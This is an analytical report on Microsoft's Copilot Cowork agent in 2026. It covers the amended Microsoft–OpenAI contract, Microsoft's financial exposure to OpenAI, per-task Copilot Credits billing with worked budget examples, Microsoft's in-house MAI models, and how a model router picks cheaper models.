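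The study is also limited as a guide to office work in other ways. It used plain text files, so it did not cover Excel workbooks or PowerPoint decks. Few people ask for 20 major restructurings of one document. Models are also improving quickly. Sixteen months separate GPT 4o from GPT 5.4, and Microsoft has since added newer models from both makers to Copilot Cowork.

The risk is modest for the account manager's meeting, because the agent writes new files without changing its sources, and she reads them before the customer does. The risk is much higher for a budget or project tracker that the agent updates every Monday, because errors carry over from one week's version to the next. Copilot Cowork's approval step offers little protection here, since a preview of an email does not show that a figure in the attached workbook changed three weeks ago. Keeping an untouched original and comparing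 the totals against it is safer, but it uses some of the time the agent saved.

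## How the launch was read in March 2026, and what the April contract changed

Commentators disagreed in March 2026 about what Copilot Cowork meant for OpenAI. Some thought Microsoft was replacing OpenAI as its main partner, others thought it was adding a second partner, and one analyst firm was more worried about Microsoft's customers. On 27 April, seven weeks after the launch, Microsoft and OpenAI amended their contract again, and the new terms help to show who was right.

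### The case for a new partner

Ross Kelly, ITPro's news and analysis editor, made the fullest case for a changed alliance in his column *Microsoft has a new AI poster child in Anthropic*. He wrote that Microsoft was "finally divesting itself – at least in some capacity – from OpenAI", and argued that this made sense because OpenAI had become a liability, Anthropic's models were better, and business customers wanted a choice.

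On the first point, Kelly listed Altman's dismissal and return, OpenAI's purchases of hardware companies, its attempt to serve consumers and businesses at once, and spending plans that seemed to be "cracking at the seams". He argued that even minor instability at OpenAI in the next five years could be a disaster for Microsoft, because OpenAI's models run throughout Microsoft's main products.

Nadella had worried about the same dependence since 2022, so the danger was real. But one of the biggest spending plans Kelly had in mind was OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Azure services from Microsoft. If OpenAI could not afford its plans, Microsoft would lose a customer as well as a supplier, and putting Claude into Copilot would help only with losing the supplier.

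Kelly's second claim was that Anthropic had been "consistently outperforming its great rival" for two years, but he cited no tests. Claude did have a good reputation inside Microsoft for spreadsheets and slides, but by spring 2026 Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were close on at least some office work. In the Microsoft Research experiment on repeated editing, their best models finished almost level. Spataro thought the lead changed hands every 60 days. If he was right, Microsoft had good reason to keep several suppliers rather than choose a new favourite.

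The third claim, about choice, has the most evidence. In January, Microsoft reported that more than 1,500 customers had used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on Foundry, its service for developers. By its next earnings call, on 29 April, that number had doubled, and over 10,000 customers had used more than one model of any kind (Microsoft, 2026). These customers build their own software and can compare models on their own tasks. The figures are weaker evidence about office workers, who mostly use whichever model Copilot gives them.

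The demand for choice also conflicts with Kelly's headline. A business that wants to choose between models does not want another exclusive supplier in place of OpenAI. Kelly seems to have partly accepted this, since he also called Anthropic a "backup option". His argument supports buying from a second supplier, a smaller change than the one he announced.

In the column, Kelly recalled that Microsoft was already exploring other makers' models for Copilot in January 2025. Lamanna remembered the idea of paying Anthropic as "heresy" that summer. Both could be true, since a company can study an option that most of its executives dislike, but Lamanna's proposal was probably less of a surprise than his account suggests.

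### What the 45 percent figure measures

TechCentral, a South African news site, took a similar line to Kelly in a headline of 10 March, "Microsoft bets on Anthropic as it loosens ties with OpenAI". The Reuters article below it was more careful. Aditya Soni wrote that Microsoft was deepening its ties with Anthropic while investors questioned its dependence on OpenAI, which made up "nearly 45%" of its cloud contract backlog.

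The 45 percent figure counts money that OpenAI had promised to pay Microsoft. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Microsoft also includes in its backlog payments it has already received for services it still has to deliver. Suppose a retailer signs a three-year Azure contract for $30 million and pays $10 million in advance. The whole $30 million enters the backlog on the first day. If Microsoft delivers a third of the service in the first year, $20 million remains in the backlog.

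Microsoft's commercial backlog was $392 billion at the end of September 2025, according to its *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*, and $625 billion three months later. Between those dates, OpenAI signed its $250 billion Azure commitment and Anthropic signed its $30 billion one. OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of the $625 billion, or about $281 billion. The total also includes Office subscriptions and other business software, so OpenAI's share of the Azure part must have been higher.

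When an analyst asked about this exposure on the January call, Amy Hood, the finance chief, said she would have looked at the number differently. The other 55 percent of the backlog, roughly $350 billion, came from a broad range of customers, products and countries, she said, and had grown 28 percent in a year. But that part included Anthropic. It must have been around $270 billion a year earlier, so if it included all of Anthropic's $30 billion, the growth without Anthropic was only about 17 percent. Hood called OpenAI "a great partnership" but did not say how it would pay.

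She had a better answer to a related worry, that Microsoft was buying chips with a six-year life against contracts that averaged two and a half years. She said the contracts for AI chips, including those with its largest customers, covered the chips' whole useful life. This protects Microsoft from being left with old chips nobody wants, provided the customer can keep paying. If OpenAI stopped paying while computing was scarce, Microsoft could rent the chips to another customer. It would be in more trouble if OpenAI failed during a general slump in AI. By June 2026, Microsoft had signed $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres, some lasting 20 years. Some of these leases depend on conditions the other party must meet, but Microsoft would owe rent on the rest whether or not OpenAI paid its bills.

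The title of The Next Platform's *Microsoft is more dependent on OpenAI than the converse* (2026) looks overstated, at least for now, given figures that Microsoft published in the summer. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft booked $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including the revenue share, and OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion at the end of the year, according to the filing quoted in Zitron's *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70% Of FY26 AI*. The $24.1 billion was about 7 percent of Microsoft's total revenue, so losing it would be noticeable but survivable.

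OpenAI's spending of $24.1 billion a year is large compared with Microsoft's AI sales but small compared with its backlog. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*, Bloomberg estimated that OpenAI provided about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue. That percentage is approximate because Bloomberg had to assume how fast the AI business grew in the last quarter to reach its figure of roughly $34 billion in annual AI sales. If OpenAI's spending stayed at the same level, it would take more than eleven years to work through the $281 billion in the backlog. Microsoft's forecasts therefore depend on OpenAI growing several times larger.

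Microsoft was also financially exposed to OpenAI as a shareholder. In the last quarter of 2025, it recorded a net gain of $10.0 billion before tax on its OpenAI investments, mostly because OpenAI's restructuring had raised the accounting value of Microsoft's stake (Microsoft, 2026). After tax, the gain made up about a fifth of Microsoft's profit for the quarter. In the previous quarter, OpenAI had reduced Microsoft's profit by $3.1 billion, according to The Next Platform.

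Adding Claude to Copilot affected only one of these forms of dependence.

| What Microsoft relied on OpenAI for | Size in early 2026 | Does buying Claude reduce the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Models for Copilot | Most everyday use | Yes |
| Payment for Azure services | About $281 billion of signed business | No |
| Value of its shares | About 27 percent of OpenAI | No |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Reportedly 20 percent | No |

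Claude could even make the last three slightly worse if Microsoft's promotion of a rival reduced OpenAI's sales. The 45 percent figure explains why investors were nervous about OpenAI, but the launch did nothing to reduce it, so it cannot be why Microsoft launched Copilot Cowork.

### A second supplier, and a different kind of lock-in

In TechFinitive's *Microsoft goes multi-model with Copilot Cowork*, J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, described a "strategic shift" by Microsoft from relying on OpenAI alone to a design that uses models from several companies, including Anthropic. Information Age's *Microsoft adds Anthropic’s Claude to Copilot* called Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI "an open marriage".

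Gownder also saw the launch as an admission that Microsoft's earlier agents had fallen short. Microsoft had talked a great deal about autonomous agents, he said, but its own had "struggled to take meaningful action" compared with Anthropic's. Spataro came close to agreeing when he told Fortune that Copilot was now "going from assistance to real doing". Microsoft took Anthropic's harness as well as Claude because it had no comparable agent of its own ready to sell. If it had only wanted to diversify its suppliers, it could have kept Claude as a menu option, as it had in Researcher.

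Gownder's reading fits the products better than Kelly's. Claude did not replace OpenAI's models as Copilot's default, and by late April Copilot's chat chose automatically among several models. Nadella told investors that customers might want to make a spreadsheet with Claude Opus and check it with OpenAI's Codex. Copilot Cowork was the exception, because it still ran only on Claude.

David Berry of Directions on Microsoft, a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, focused more on the effects on those customers. He agreed that Microsoft was reducing its dependence on OpenAI, but argued that the risk of lock-in, of being unable to leave a supplier without great cost, was moving from the model to Microsoft's own platform. He first published his report in January 2026 and updated it in June.

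A business using Copilot can switch from GPT to Claude with a click if its administrator allows it, but moving to a different office assistant is harder. Copilot's usefulness comes largely from Work IQ, the permissions already set on every file, and the agents that staff have built in Copilot Studio. A company with 40 such agents, for example to answer questions about leave and expenses, would have to rebuild and test each one elsewhere. Berry added that as models become more alike, customers gain less from picking one, so Microsoft's software will increasingly select the model for them.

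Nadella described much the same strategy in April, from the seller's side. He said Microsoft's core goal was to "decouple the harness from the models" and let the customer's data make the difference. The data behind Work IQ exceeded 17 exabytes, or 17 billion gigabytes, and was growing by 35 percent a year. Conversations with Copilot and the files it creates add to that data. A company that has used Copilot heavily for three years would therefore leave more behind by switching than one that signed up last month.

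The lock is incomplete, since Anthropic's own products can retrieve information from Microsoft 365. Nadella was also still some way from his goal in April, when Copilot Cowork relied on Anthropic's harness. But Berry warned that paying a second supplier would raise Microsoft's costs, and that Microsoft would probably respond by charging customers for use on top of the monthly fee, which it soon did.

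Gownder's and Berry's accounts are compatible, because Microsoft can depend less on any one model maker while its customers depend more on Microsoft. In both accounts, OpenAI remains a supplier.

### Whether Anthropic was a safer supplier

Kelly's argument also assumed that Anthropic would be less trouble than OpenAI. Anthropic's leadership had been steadier, but Microsoft was better protected against OpenAI than against Anthropic if either supplier failed, raised its prices or competed harder.

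Until 2032, Microsoft could use its own machines to run the OpenAI models it already had, even if OpenAI collapsed, but it had no such right to Claude. If Anthropic had ended the arrangement in April 2026, Copilot Cowork would have stopped working until Microsoft switched it to another model. The same was true of the agent in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, which according to Berry also needed Claude. If Anthropic ran short of computing power, Microsoft could not make up the shortage from its own data centres without Anthropic's agreement. Government customers could not use Claude in Copilot, so OpenAI remained the only one of the two companies whose models they could use there.

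Having both suppliers was still safer for Microsoft than relying on either alone, because it could keep using Claude during a boardroom dispute at OpenAI, or GPT if one of Anthropic's hosts failed. It had less protection if investors lost enthusiasm for AI, since both companies had promised to buy far more computing than their sales could yet pay for.

### OpenAI's deal with Amazon

While commentators were discussing Microsoft's new supplier, Anthropic, Microsoft was quarrelling with OpenAI about one of OpenAI's suppliers, Amazon. In February 2026 Amazon announced plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. In return, Amazon Web Services became the only outside cloud company to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a platform on which businesses build and manage teams of AI agents (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). OpenAI also planned to use two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's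 own AI chip. These plans were in addition to the $38 billion contract the two companies had signed the previous November.

OpenAI had been free to rent computing from companies other than Microsoft since 2025, but Frontier was harder to classify under the October contract. That contract let OpenAI offer some products on any cloud but required those sold through its API to stay on Azure. An agent platform resembles both kinds of product. A customer might see a finished product with its own screens and controls, but every agent calls OpenAI's models much as an outside program would through the API.

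In March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering suing Amazon and OpenAI for breaching its exclusive rights, according to CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share*. Weeks earlier, Microsoft and OpenAI had issued their reassuring joint statement about deals like OpenAI's with Amazon, and Microsoft did not end up suing.

Neither company gave the Amazon deal as a reason for the April amendment, but the amendment removed the rule that Microsoft had reportedly said the deal broke. It came two months after the deal and about a month after the threat of a lawsuit, and the timing seems very unlikely to be a coincidence. Foley thought the new contract gave Microsoft's "official blessing" to what was already happening. That is true of Frontier and of OpenAI's use of other companies' data centres, but the amendment went further by opening up the API.

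### The terms of 27 April

OpenAI (2026) published the amendment as five short points. They are a summary, and the contract itself is not public.

Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, so Amazon or a company that competes with Office could in principle obtain similar rights. Almost nothing changed for Copilot, because Microsoft can still run the models on its own chips and alter them for its own purposes. On the call two days later, Nadella said Microsoft had a "frontier model, royalty free" until 2032 and that it would "fully plan to exploit it". As examples of work already based on OpenAI's technology, he cited Work IQ's multi-step search and a version of Researcher that spends longer on harder questions.

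**Other clouds.** OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud company. Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner, and new products will appear first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Foley paraphrases this as unable *or* unwilling, but the published wording requires both, so OpenAI apparently can't launch elsewhere first merely because Azure lacks a feature that Microsoft is willing to add. The announcement does not specify how long Azure's head start lasts, so its value to Azure is unclear.

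The April contract ends Microsoft's payments to OpenAI, which were reportedly about 20 percent of what Microsoft earned from selling OpenAI's models on Azure.

**OpenAI's payments to Microsoft** continue through 2030 at the same percentage, reportedly also 20, up to a total that the companies have not disclosed. The payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress. Under the October terms, they would have lasted only until an expert panel agreed that OpenAI had achieved AGI.

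Suppose, for example, that the cap is $50 billion. At 20 percent, OpenAI would reach it after $250 billion in revenue. If that happened by the end of 2029, OpenAI would pay Microsoft nothing in 2030. If OpenAI didn't reach that revenue while the payments lasted, the cap would have no effect. OpenAI keeps more if it does very well, and Microsoft no longer risks losing the payments because of a declaration about AGI. Hood told investors that the predictability was "a real positive".

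**The shares.** Microsoft remains a major shareholder, so it still benefits if OpenAI becomes more valuable by selling through Amazon.

Together, the two changes to the revenue share alter how much Microsoft earns from each kind of sale. The table uses the reported 20 percent rate and excludes the cost of running the models.

| A customer spends $100 on an OpenAI model | Microsoft's share before | Microsoft's share now |
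|---|---|---|
| Through Azure | About $80 | $100 |
| Directly from OpenAI | $20 | $20, until OpenAI reaches the cap |
| Through another cloud company's API service | Nothing, as OpenAI could rarely sell this way | Presumably a fifth of what OpenAI receives, until the cap |

Azure may lose some customers who chose it only because no other large cloud sold GPT. Microsoft earns more from those who stay, and it probably still earns something from those who leave.

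The announcement does not mention OpenAI's $250 billion Azure commitment, but there is no sign that the amendment reduced it. On its July call, Microsoft reported a backlog of $678 billion at the end of June. All the growth in the last quarter had come from customers other than the leading AI laboratories. If OpenAI's part had stayed at about $281 billion since December, it made up roughly 41 percent of the total. The amendment may have made the commitment safer, because OpenAI needs enormous sales to pay for that much computing and can now sell through every large cloud company.

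### What each side gave up

Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence, its control over OpenAI's API and any share of OpenAI's revenue above the cap. OpenAI gave up its income from Microsoft's sales and the chance to end its own payments early by reaching AGI. In exchange, OpenAI can sell to businesses that will not move to Azure, and it no longer has to argue with Microsoft about which products belong on Azure.

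Microsoft gave up rights that mattered mainly to Azure and kept the ones that mattered to Copilot. If it had been abandoning OpenAI for Anthropic, it would have had little reason to hold on to OpenAI's models until 2032, or to tell investors how fully it meant to use them. The terms fit much better with Gownder's view that Microsoft wanted several suppliers. OpenAI was diversifying too, by finding more places to sell.

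Two analysts at Directions on Microsoft gave Foley their views on the day. Wes Miller thought that both companies were acknowledging with the amendment that neither was clearly in the lead any more. He also expected it to distract regulators who were worried about Microsoft locking customers in. Berry thought Microsoft had the better position, because it can pick the best models from any maker, while OpenAI has to keep making the best ones to attract cloud companies. He added that Microsoft was "reducing its exposure to OpenAI" and working with Anthropic, "arguably" now the industry's leader. He is right if he means exposure to OpenAI's models, but Microsoft's exposure to OpenAI as a customer and as an investment stayed about the same.

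The amendment also strengthens Berry's earlier point about lock-in. While Azure was the only large cloud selling GPT, access to the model was a reason to choose Microsoft. Once Amazon and Google can sell it too, Microsoft has to compete on what surrounds the model, such as Work IQ, Office and the controls that IT departments already use, which also make customers slow to leave.

The April contract had a less obvious effect on Anthropic. Microsoft now keeps all the revenue when it sells an OpenAI model on Azure, but it still has to share the revenue when it sells Claude. Hood told investors that, inside Copilot, the technology Microsoft gets from its partnerships is "obviously free to us for a long time". Claude is not free in that sense, and at the end of April Copilot Cowork could run only on Claude.

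## General availability, metered billing and Microsoft's own models, June to July 2026

On 16 June 2026 Microsoft released Copilot Cowork to Microsoft 365 Copilot customers worldwide and began charging for each task. Claude was no longer the only model available, and Microsoft promised a cheaper one called Cowork 1. Three weeks later, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had started replacing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in some Office features with its own. Cost was the main reason for both the new charges and the cheaper models.

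### The June release

The standard models were Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available*. Customers in the Frontier program could also choose OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Microsoft recommended an automatic model setting for most work, Opus for difficult tasks and Sonnet for quick ones. In another option, Sonnet did the work and Opus reviewed it.

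Once GPT-5.5 was available, the automatic setting sent slides and graphics to Anthropic's models and research with citations to OpenAI's, according to ilyagrebnov. GPT-5.5 ran on Azure and, unlike Claude, was covered by the EU Data Boundary. But a company that refused Anthropic altogether still could not use Copilot Cowork. In October, Microsoft's *Copilot Credits licensing guidance* still listed "Anthropic enabled in the tenant" among the conditions for using it.

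Microsoft reported that more than half of the Fortune 500 were using the agent after three months of preview. It did not say how many employees at each company used it, so a company with a dozen testers counts as much as one with thousands. The preview also had no usage charges. From June, the agent stayed off until an administrator enabled it, and companies that had used the preview started paying on 1 July.

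### Why Microsoft dropped the flat fee

In March Microsoft had told Reuters that the $30 Copilot licence would cover some use of Copilot Cowork. By the summer it covered none, so customers needed the licence to use the agent and also paid for every task.

Charles Lamanna explained the decision in Axios' *Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork* (2026). Testing had convinced Microsoft that it could not offer unlimited use, because some people ran "hundreds of tasks a week" and the costs "can go very high".

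A person chatting with Copilot usually reads one answer before asking the next question, which limits how much computing one employee can use in a day. An agent works while its user does something else, and it can run tasks on a schedule. Microsoft's July estimate for a light task starts at $1, and at that price 200 tasks a week come to about $870 a month. Even if Microsoft's own costs were only a quarter of that, it would spend more than $200 a month on a customer who paid $30.

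If Microsoft had set a higher flat fee based on average use, people who rarely used the agent would have had a reason to cancel. That would have raised the average among those who stayed and forced the fee up again. A limit on the number of tasks would not have worked well either, since one task can cost many times as much as another.

Microsoft also introduced usage-based billing in other products. Foley noted that it had charged GitHub Copilot users by usage since 1 June. On 16 June, it began charging for Work IQ when customers' own agents call it from outside Copilot. Ordinary Copilot chat, the assistant in Word and Excel, and Researcher stayed within the flat fee, so Microsoft still pays the cost when a customer uses an expensive model in those products.

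### What the meter counts

Microsoft bills in Copilot Credits, which cost one cent each. Its *Copilot Credits Guide* (2026) divides the cost of a task into four parts. The earlier example of an account manager preparing for a customer meeting illustrates them.

**Model use** is the work Claude does in planning the task and writing the briefing. A more capable model costs more.

**Context retrieval** is Work IQ's search for the relevant emails, files and meeting records.

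**Tool calls** are actions such as creating the slides or adding preparation time to the calendar.

**Runtime** is the cloud service that keeps the agent going until it finishes, including while the account manager's laptop is off.

Work IQ searches also raise the charge for the model, because Claude reads each email they find, often again at every later step. If a search returns 20,000 tokens and the task has 15 steps left, Claude could process 300,000 tokens because of that one search, even if it returned the wrong files. Microsoft says Work IQ can reduce the tokens needed for retrieval and tool use by "up to 80%", but that is a maximum, not an average.

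Tool calls are probably a small part of the bill. Developers who use Work IQ's tools outside Copilot pay a tenth of a credit per call, so 50 calls cost them five cents. If Copilot Cowork's rate is similar, the other three inputs must account for most of the price of a task that costs several dollars.

Users can see a task's cost as it runs, but not before they start it. By late August, they could also choose the model's effort level, with higher levels using more credits, and type a command to see roughly how many credits the task had used so far.

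### A monthly bill for ten people

According to Microsoft, customers asked most often about budgeting. It responded with estimates for three kinds of task. A light task uses a few sources and produces at most one output. A medium task uses several sources and produces two or more outputs. A heavy task searches widely, reasons at length and produces many outputs. Microsoft's budgeting spreadsheet assumes Opus 4.8 throughout, so tasks that run on Sonnet should cost less.

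The June figures below come from the consultancy Redress Compliance and the July ones from HubSite 365's *Copilot Cowork Pricing*.

| Task | Credits, June estimate | Credits, July estimate | Cost in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 70 to 200 | 100 to 300 | $1 to $3 |
| Medium | 400 to 600 | 400 to 700 | $4 to $7 |
| Heavy | Over 1,500 | Over 700 | Over $7 |

Licensing School's *Copilot Credits Guide* (2026) also lists the higher starting point for light tasks and the lower one for heavy tasks. The lower starting point for heavy tasks is not a price cut, because a credit still costs one cent and a task that uses 1,000 credits costs $10 under either set of estimates. In June such a task fell into a gap between medium and heavy, and in July Microsoft classified it as heavy.

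Microsoft tells customers to estimate their bill by grouping users by how much they use the agent, estimating how many tasks of each kind each group will run, and multiplying by a typical price. For example, a team of ten might have six people who use the agent occasionally, three who use it regularly and one who relies on it. In this example, a light task costs $2 and a medium one $5.50, the midpoints of the July ranges. A heavy task is assumed to cost $10, because Microsoft gives no upper limit.

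| Users | Light tasks each | Medium tasks each | Heavy tasks each | Cost per person | Cost per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six occasional | 10 | 2 | 0 | $31 | $186 |
| Three regular | 20 | 8 | 2 | $104 | $312 |
| One heavy | 40 | 20 | 10 | $290 | $290 |
| Whole team | | | | | $788 |

The team's ten Copilot licences add $300, bringing the total to $1,088 a month before the underlying Office subscriptions. One person accounts for more than a third of the usage charges. The estimate is very uncertain. The same number of tasks would cost $496 if every task were at the bottom of its range, and $1,112 if light and medium tasks were at the top of theirs and heavy ones cost $15 each.

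Administrators can set monthly limits for the organisation, groups and individuals, according to Microsoft's *Managing AI experiences enabled by usage-based billing*. Someone who reaches the limit loses access until the first of the next month, unless an administrator raises it. With a personal limit of $150, this team's heaviest user would run out shortly after the middle of the month. Companies can also pay in advance for a discount of 5 to 20 percent. The smallest package, 300,000 credits, saves $150 on a list price of $3,000. Unused credits expire after a year.

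Usage charges can easily exceed licence fees in a large company too. Directions on Microsoft (2026) considered an employer with 6,000 Copilot licences, which cost $2.16 million a year. If only one employee in ten used $100 of agent work a week, the employer would owe another $3.12 million a year. Customers therefore have good reason to ask whether another agent would do the work for less.

### Microsoft's comparison with Claude Cowork

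When it released the agent, Microsoft claimed that a prompt cost 30 to 40 percent less in Copilot Cowork than in Claude Cowork connected to Microsoft 365. Its own staff ran the tests in June, using Opus 4.8 in both products. They ran 12 light, medium and heavy prompts a total of 125 times, or about five times per prompt in each product if they divided the runs evenly.

Microsoft sensibly used the same model for both, which removes the most obvious reason for a difference in cost. The result also fits Microsoft's argument that Work IQ finds the right material with less reading. But Microsoft calculated the two costs differently. For Claude Cowork, it applied Anthropic's public API prices to the tokens and also counted use of the Microsoft 365 connector. For Copilot Cowork, it used "variable rates" for the four inputs, based on its internal logs.

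Microsoft's description of the method refers to both "costs" and "prices" and doesn't make clear whether the rates for Copilot Cowork included Microsoft's profit. If they did not, Microsoft compared its own costs with Anthropic's selling prices. Suppose a task costs Microsoft $2 to run and would cost $3 at Anthropic's public prices. Microsoft could report a saving of a third, but a customer charged 300 credits ($3) would save nothing.

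Even if the saving is real, it could come from using fewer tokens or from paying less per token, since Microsoft may get a discount on Claude. Token counts for each product would help distinguish these explanations, but Microsoft published only the percentage.

It also reported nothing about the quality of the results. An agent that reads three emails instead of thirty costs less to run, but it may miss the one in which the customer changed the order. The saving is lost if the user then has to run the task again.

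Twelve prompts are a small sample, and Microsoft chose them. They all concerned work data, where Work IQ should help most, so they are a poor guide to jobs such as sorting a folder on the user's own computer, which was one of Anthropic's first examples of what Claude Cowork could do. Not everyone who uses Claude Cowork pays API prices, as individuals can use it on a $20 monthly plan. The comparison covers only the cost of each run and excludes both that subscription and Microsoft's $30 licence.

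The test is some evidence that a company already paying for Copilot would have lower costs when an agent works mainly with its Microsoft 365 data. To check this, the company would have to run its own tasks in both products and compare the results and the bills.

### Cowork 1

Microsoft announced in June that Cowork 1 would arrive "in the coming weeks" and handle everyday tasks at a substantially lower cost. It described Cowork 1 as a fine-tuned model, which is an existing model trained further on a particular kind of work, but did not name the base model in the announcement.

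The most likely base model for Cowork 1 was DeepSeek V4, from a Chinese developer that lets others download and run its models. On the day of the release, Microsoft told Axios that it was considering a cheaper alternative to Claude and GPT in Copilot Cowork, which might be a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek V4 or another open model. Axios does not use the name Cowork 1, but Microsoft described both models as cheaper and due within weeks, and mentioned work to reduce bias in each. Foley called Cowork 1 "Microsoft-developed", which could be true of the fine-tuning even if another company had trained the base model.

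With an open model, Microsoft could run the agent on its own machines without paying another company for each token, but the political risk was greater. A DeepSeek model would probably draw scrutiny from the Trump administration, according to *Microsoft DeepSeek* (Constantin, 2026). Microsoft told Axios that the model would be optional and that customers' data would stay in Azure. Keeping the data in Azure addresses the worry about sending company documents to China, but it would not satisfy anyone who objects on principle to a Chinese model in American office software.

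TestingCatalog's *Microsoft evaluates different open models for Cowork* reported that Microsoft was evaluating several open models, which would compete with the MAI models from Microsoft's own AI division. Microsoft had introduced seven MAI models only two weeks earlier, but it apparently did not consider any of them an obvious choice for long agent tasks.

There is no public evidence that Cowork 1 ever shipped. Ten weeks after the announcement, Microsoft's release log for the agent still listed the model as "coming soon" and had no entry for its launch. The models Microsoft added to the agent in mid-November came from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to its *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026). Microsoft may have delayed or abandoned Cowork 1, or released the same work under another name. The base model also remains unconfirmed, since Microsoft had promised Axios it would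 confirm which cheaper model it had chosen when it released one.

### MAI models in Excel, Outlook and GitHub Copilot

Microsoft began using its own models for simpler work. On 7 July Bloomberg cited a person familiar with Microsoft's AI strategy as saying that the company was increasingly concerned about the cost of OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models. According to *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026), "tens of thousands of prompts" in applications such as Excel and Outlook had moved to Microsoft's MAI models. The reports do not identify which Excel and Outlook functions were involved.

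| Product | Microsoft's model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Excel and Outlook | An MAI model, not named | Handles some prompts that outside models used to answer |
| GitHub Copilot for individuals | MAI-Code-1-Flash | Becomes the default in the automatic setting, in place of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 |
| Teams and Copilot | MAI-Transcribe-1 | Turns speech into text, in tests |
| Bing and PowerPoint | MAI-Image-2 | Makes images |

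Foley's June report describes the GitHub change, and *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) describes the last two.

The word "ditching" in Wheatley's headline is too strong. Stan reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still handled most of the traffic, and Wheatley notes that Copilot handles many millions of prompts a week. The source gave no period for the "tens of thousands", but if Microsoft had moved 50,000 prompts a week out of 10 million, that would be half of one percent.

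Simple, frequent tasks are the easiest to move because a smaller model can do them well enough. MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's first model trained to reason through a problem before answering, uses 35 billion of its weights for each token. Using fewer weights per token reduces the computing needed for each answer. MAI-Thinking-1 matched the older Claude Opus 4.6 at coding in blind tests, but Microsoft has acknowledged that the MAI models are less advanced than the leading ones.

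That difference matters much less in a short task. If one model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and another 97 percent, a user who asks for a one-line summary of an email will rarely notice. Over 20 steps, though, errors add up as in the earlier Excel example, and the chance of getting every step right falls to 82 percent for the first model and 54 percent for the second. A bad summary is also easier to spot than a wrong formula in the middle of a workbook.

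Frequent tasks also offer larger total savings. If a feature answers 10 million requests a week and a smaller model saves a fifth of a cent on each, Microsoft saves about $1 million a year. Microsoft can keep that money in Excel and Outlook, where customers pay a flat fee for Copilot. In Copilot Cowork, the price of a task depends partly on the model, so a cheaper model should also reduce the customer's bill.

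Microsoft avoids a payment to Anthropic when an MAI model replaces Claude. Replacing an OpenAI model mainly frees scarce chips for other work, because Microsoft pays no fee per token for OpenAI's models. Stan mentions data residency, meaning which country or region processes a customer's data, as a second reason for the change. That mostly favours MAI over Claude, since OpenAI's models in Copilot already ran on Azure.

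That summer, Microsoft publicly presented its own models as an efficient addition and continued to offer the others. GitHub's users could still choose another model, and on the July earnings call Nadella described models in general as "an input". Microsoft also worked with OpenAI to adapt the new GPT-5.6 models to Office tasks, added them to Copilot Cowork and made GPT-5.6 "the preferred model for Microsoft 365 Copilot", as ilyagrebnov records.

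## Routing work to cheaper models while competing with Anthropic, September to December 2026

By October 2026 Copilot was sending more of its Office work to OpenAI's models again, according to Holmes's article that month on Charles Lamanna, which Parekh summarised. These models had caught up with Claude, and Microsoft pays no fee each time it uses them. Holmes also reported that Microsoft was still on track to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year. That autumn Anthropic released its own spreadsheet, and Microsoft put Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside the Copilot app.

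### Back toward OpenAI

The shift concerned agent mode, which customers first saw in Excel. It makes OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reason for longer before and during a task. Lamanna found it gave better results on almost every kind of task and made it the default in spring 2026, according to 爱范儿's *靠押注Claude，他成了微软下一任CEO热门人选* (2026), a fuller Chinese summary of the same article. Microsoft's internal measures of customer satisfaction then rose clearly.

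The change also made each request more expensive for Microsoft, because a model that reasons for longer produces more tokens. Copilot was gaining users quickly, so the number of requests was rising too.

As OpenAI's models improved, Lamanna told his teams to rely on them more for agent mode. His judgement that they had improved carries some weight, because he had built his reputation inside Microsoft by arguing for Claude and had little reason to play down its lead. The Microsoft Research experiment on repeated editing, in which the best Claude and GPT models had finished almost level, also gives it some outside support. But Lamanna was also trying to save money, and for that OpenAI's models only had to be good enough for the work.

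Microsoft kept offering Claude to its customers. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, and Office Watch's *GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Copilot* (2026) reported that by 3 October people could choose it in Copilot, alongside OpenAI's new GPT 6.1 Sol. The change was mainly in which model Copilot chose for people who left the model setting on "auto", as most Office users did.

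### How the router chooses

The auto setting uses a model router, software that decides which model handles each request. Lamanna's teams built the router around a language model developed at Microsoft. The router is supposed to pick the cheapest model that can do the job without loss of quality.

Suppose, for example, that Copilot has three models. Model A belongs to an outside company that charges for every use. Microsoft licenses model B and runs it on its own chips. Model C is a small model that Microsoft made itself.

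| Invented model | Quality score | Fee to the supplier, per task | Computing cost to Microsoft, per task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, bought per use | 92 | 40 cents | 0 | 40 cents |
| B, under licence | 84 | 0 | 15 cents | 15 cents |
| C, Microsoft's own | 70 | 0 | 3 cents | 3 cents |

The router first estimates how good the answer has to be, then picks the model with the lowest total cost among those that meet that minimum. If summarising an email needs a score of 65, all three models qualify and the router picks C, at 3 cents. For an Excel budget that needs a score of 88, it picks A, the only model that qualifies, at 40 cents.

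On a day with 600 summaries and 400 budgets, Microsoft would spend $18 on the summaries and $160 on the budgets, a total of $178. Sending everything to A, the best model, would cost $400.

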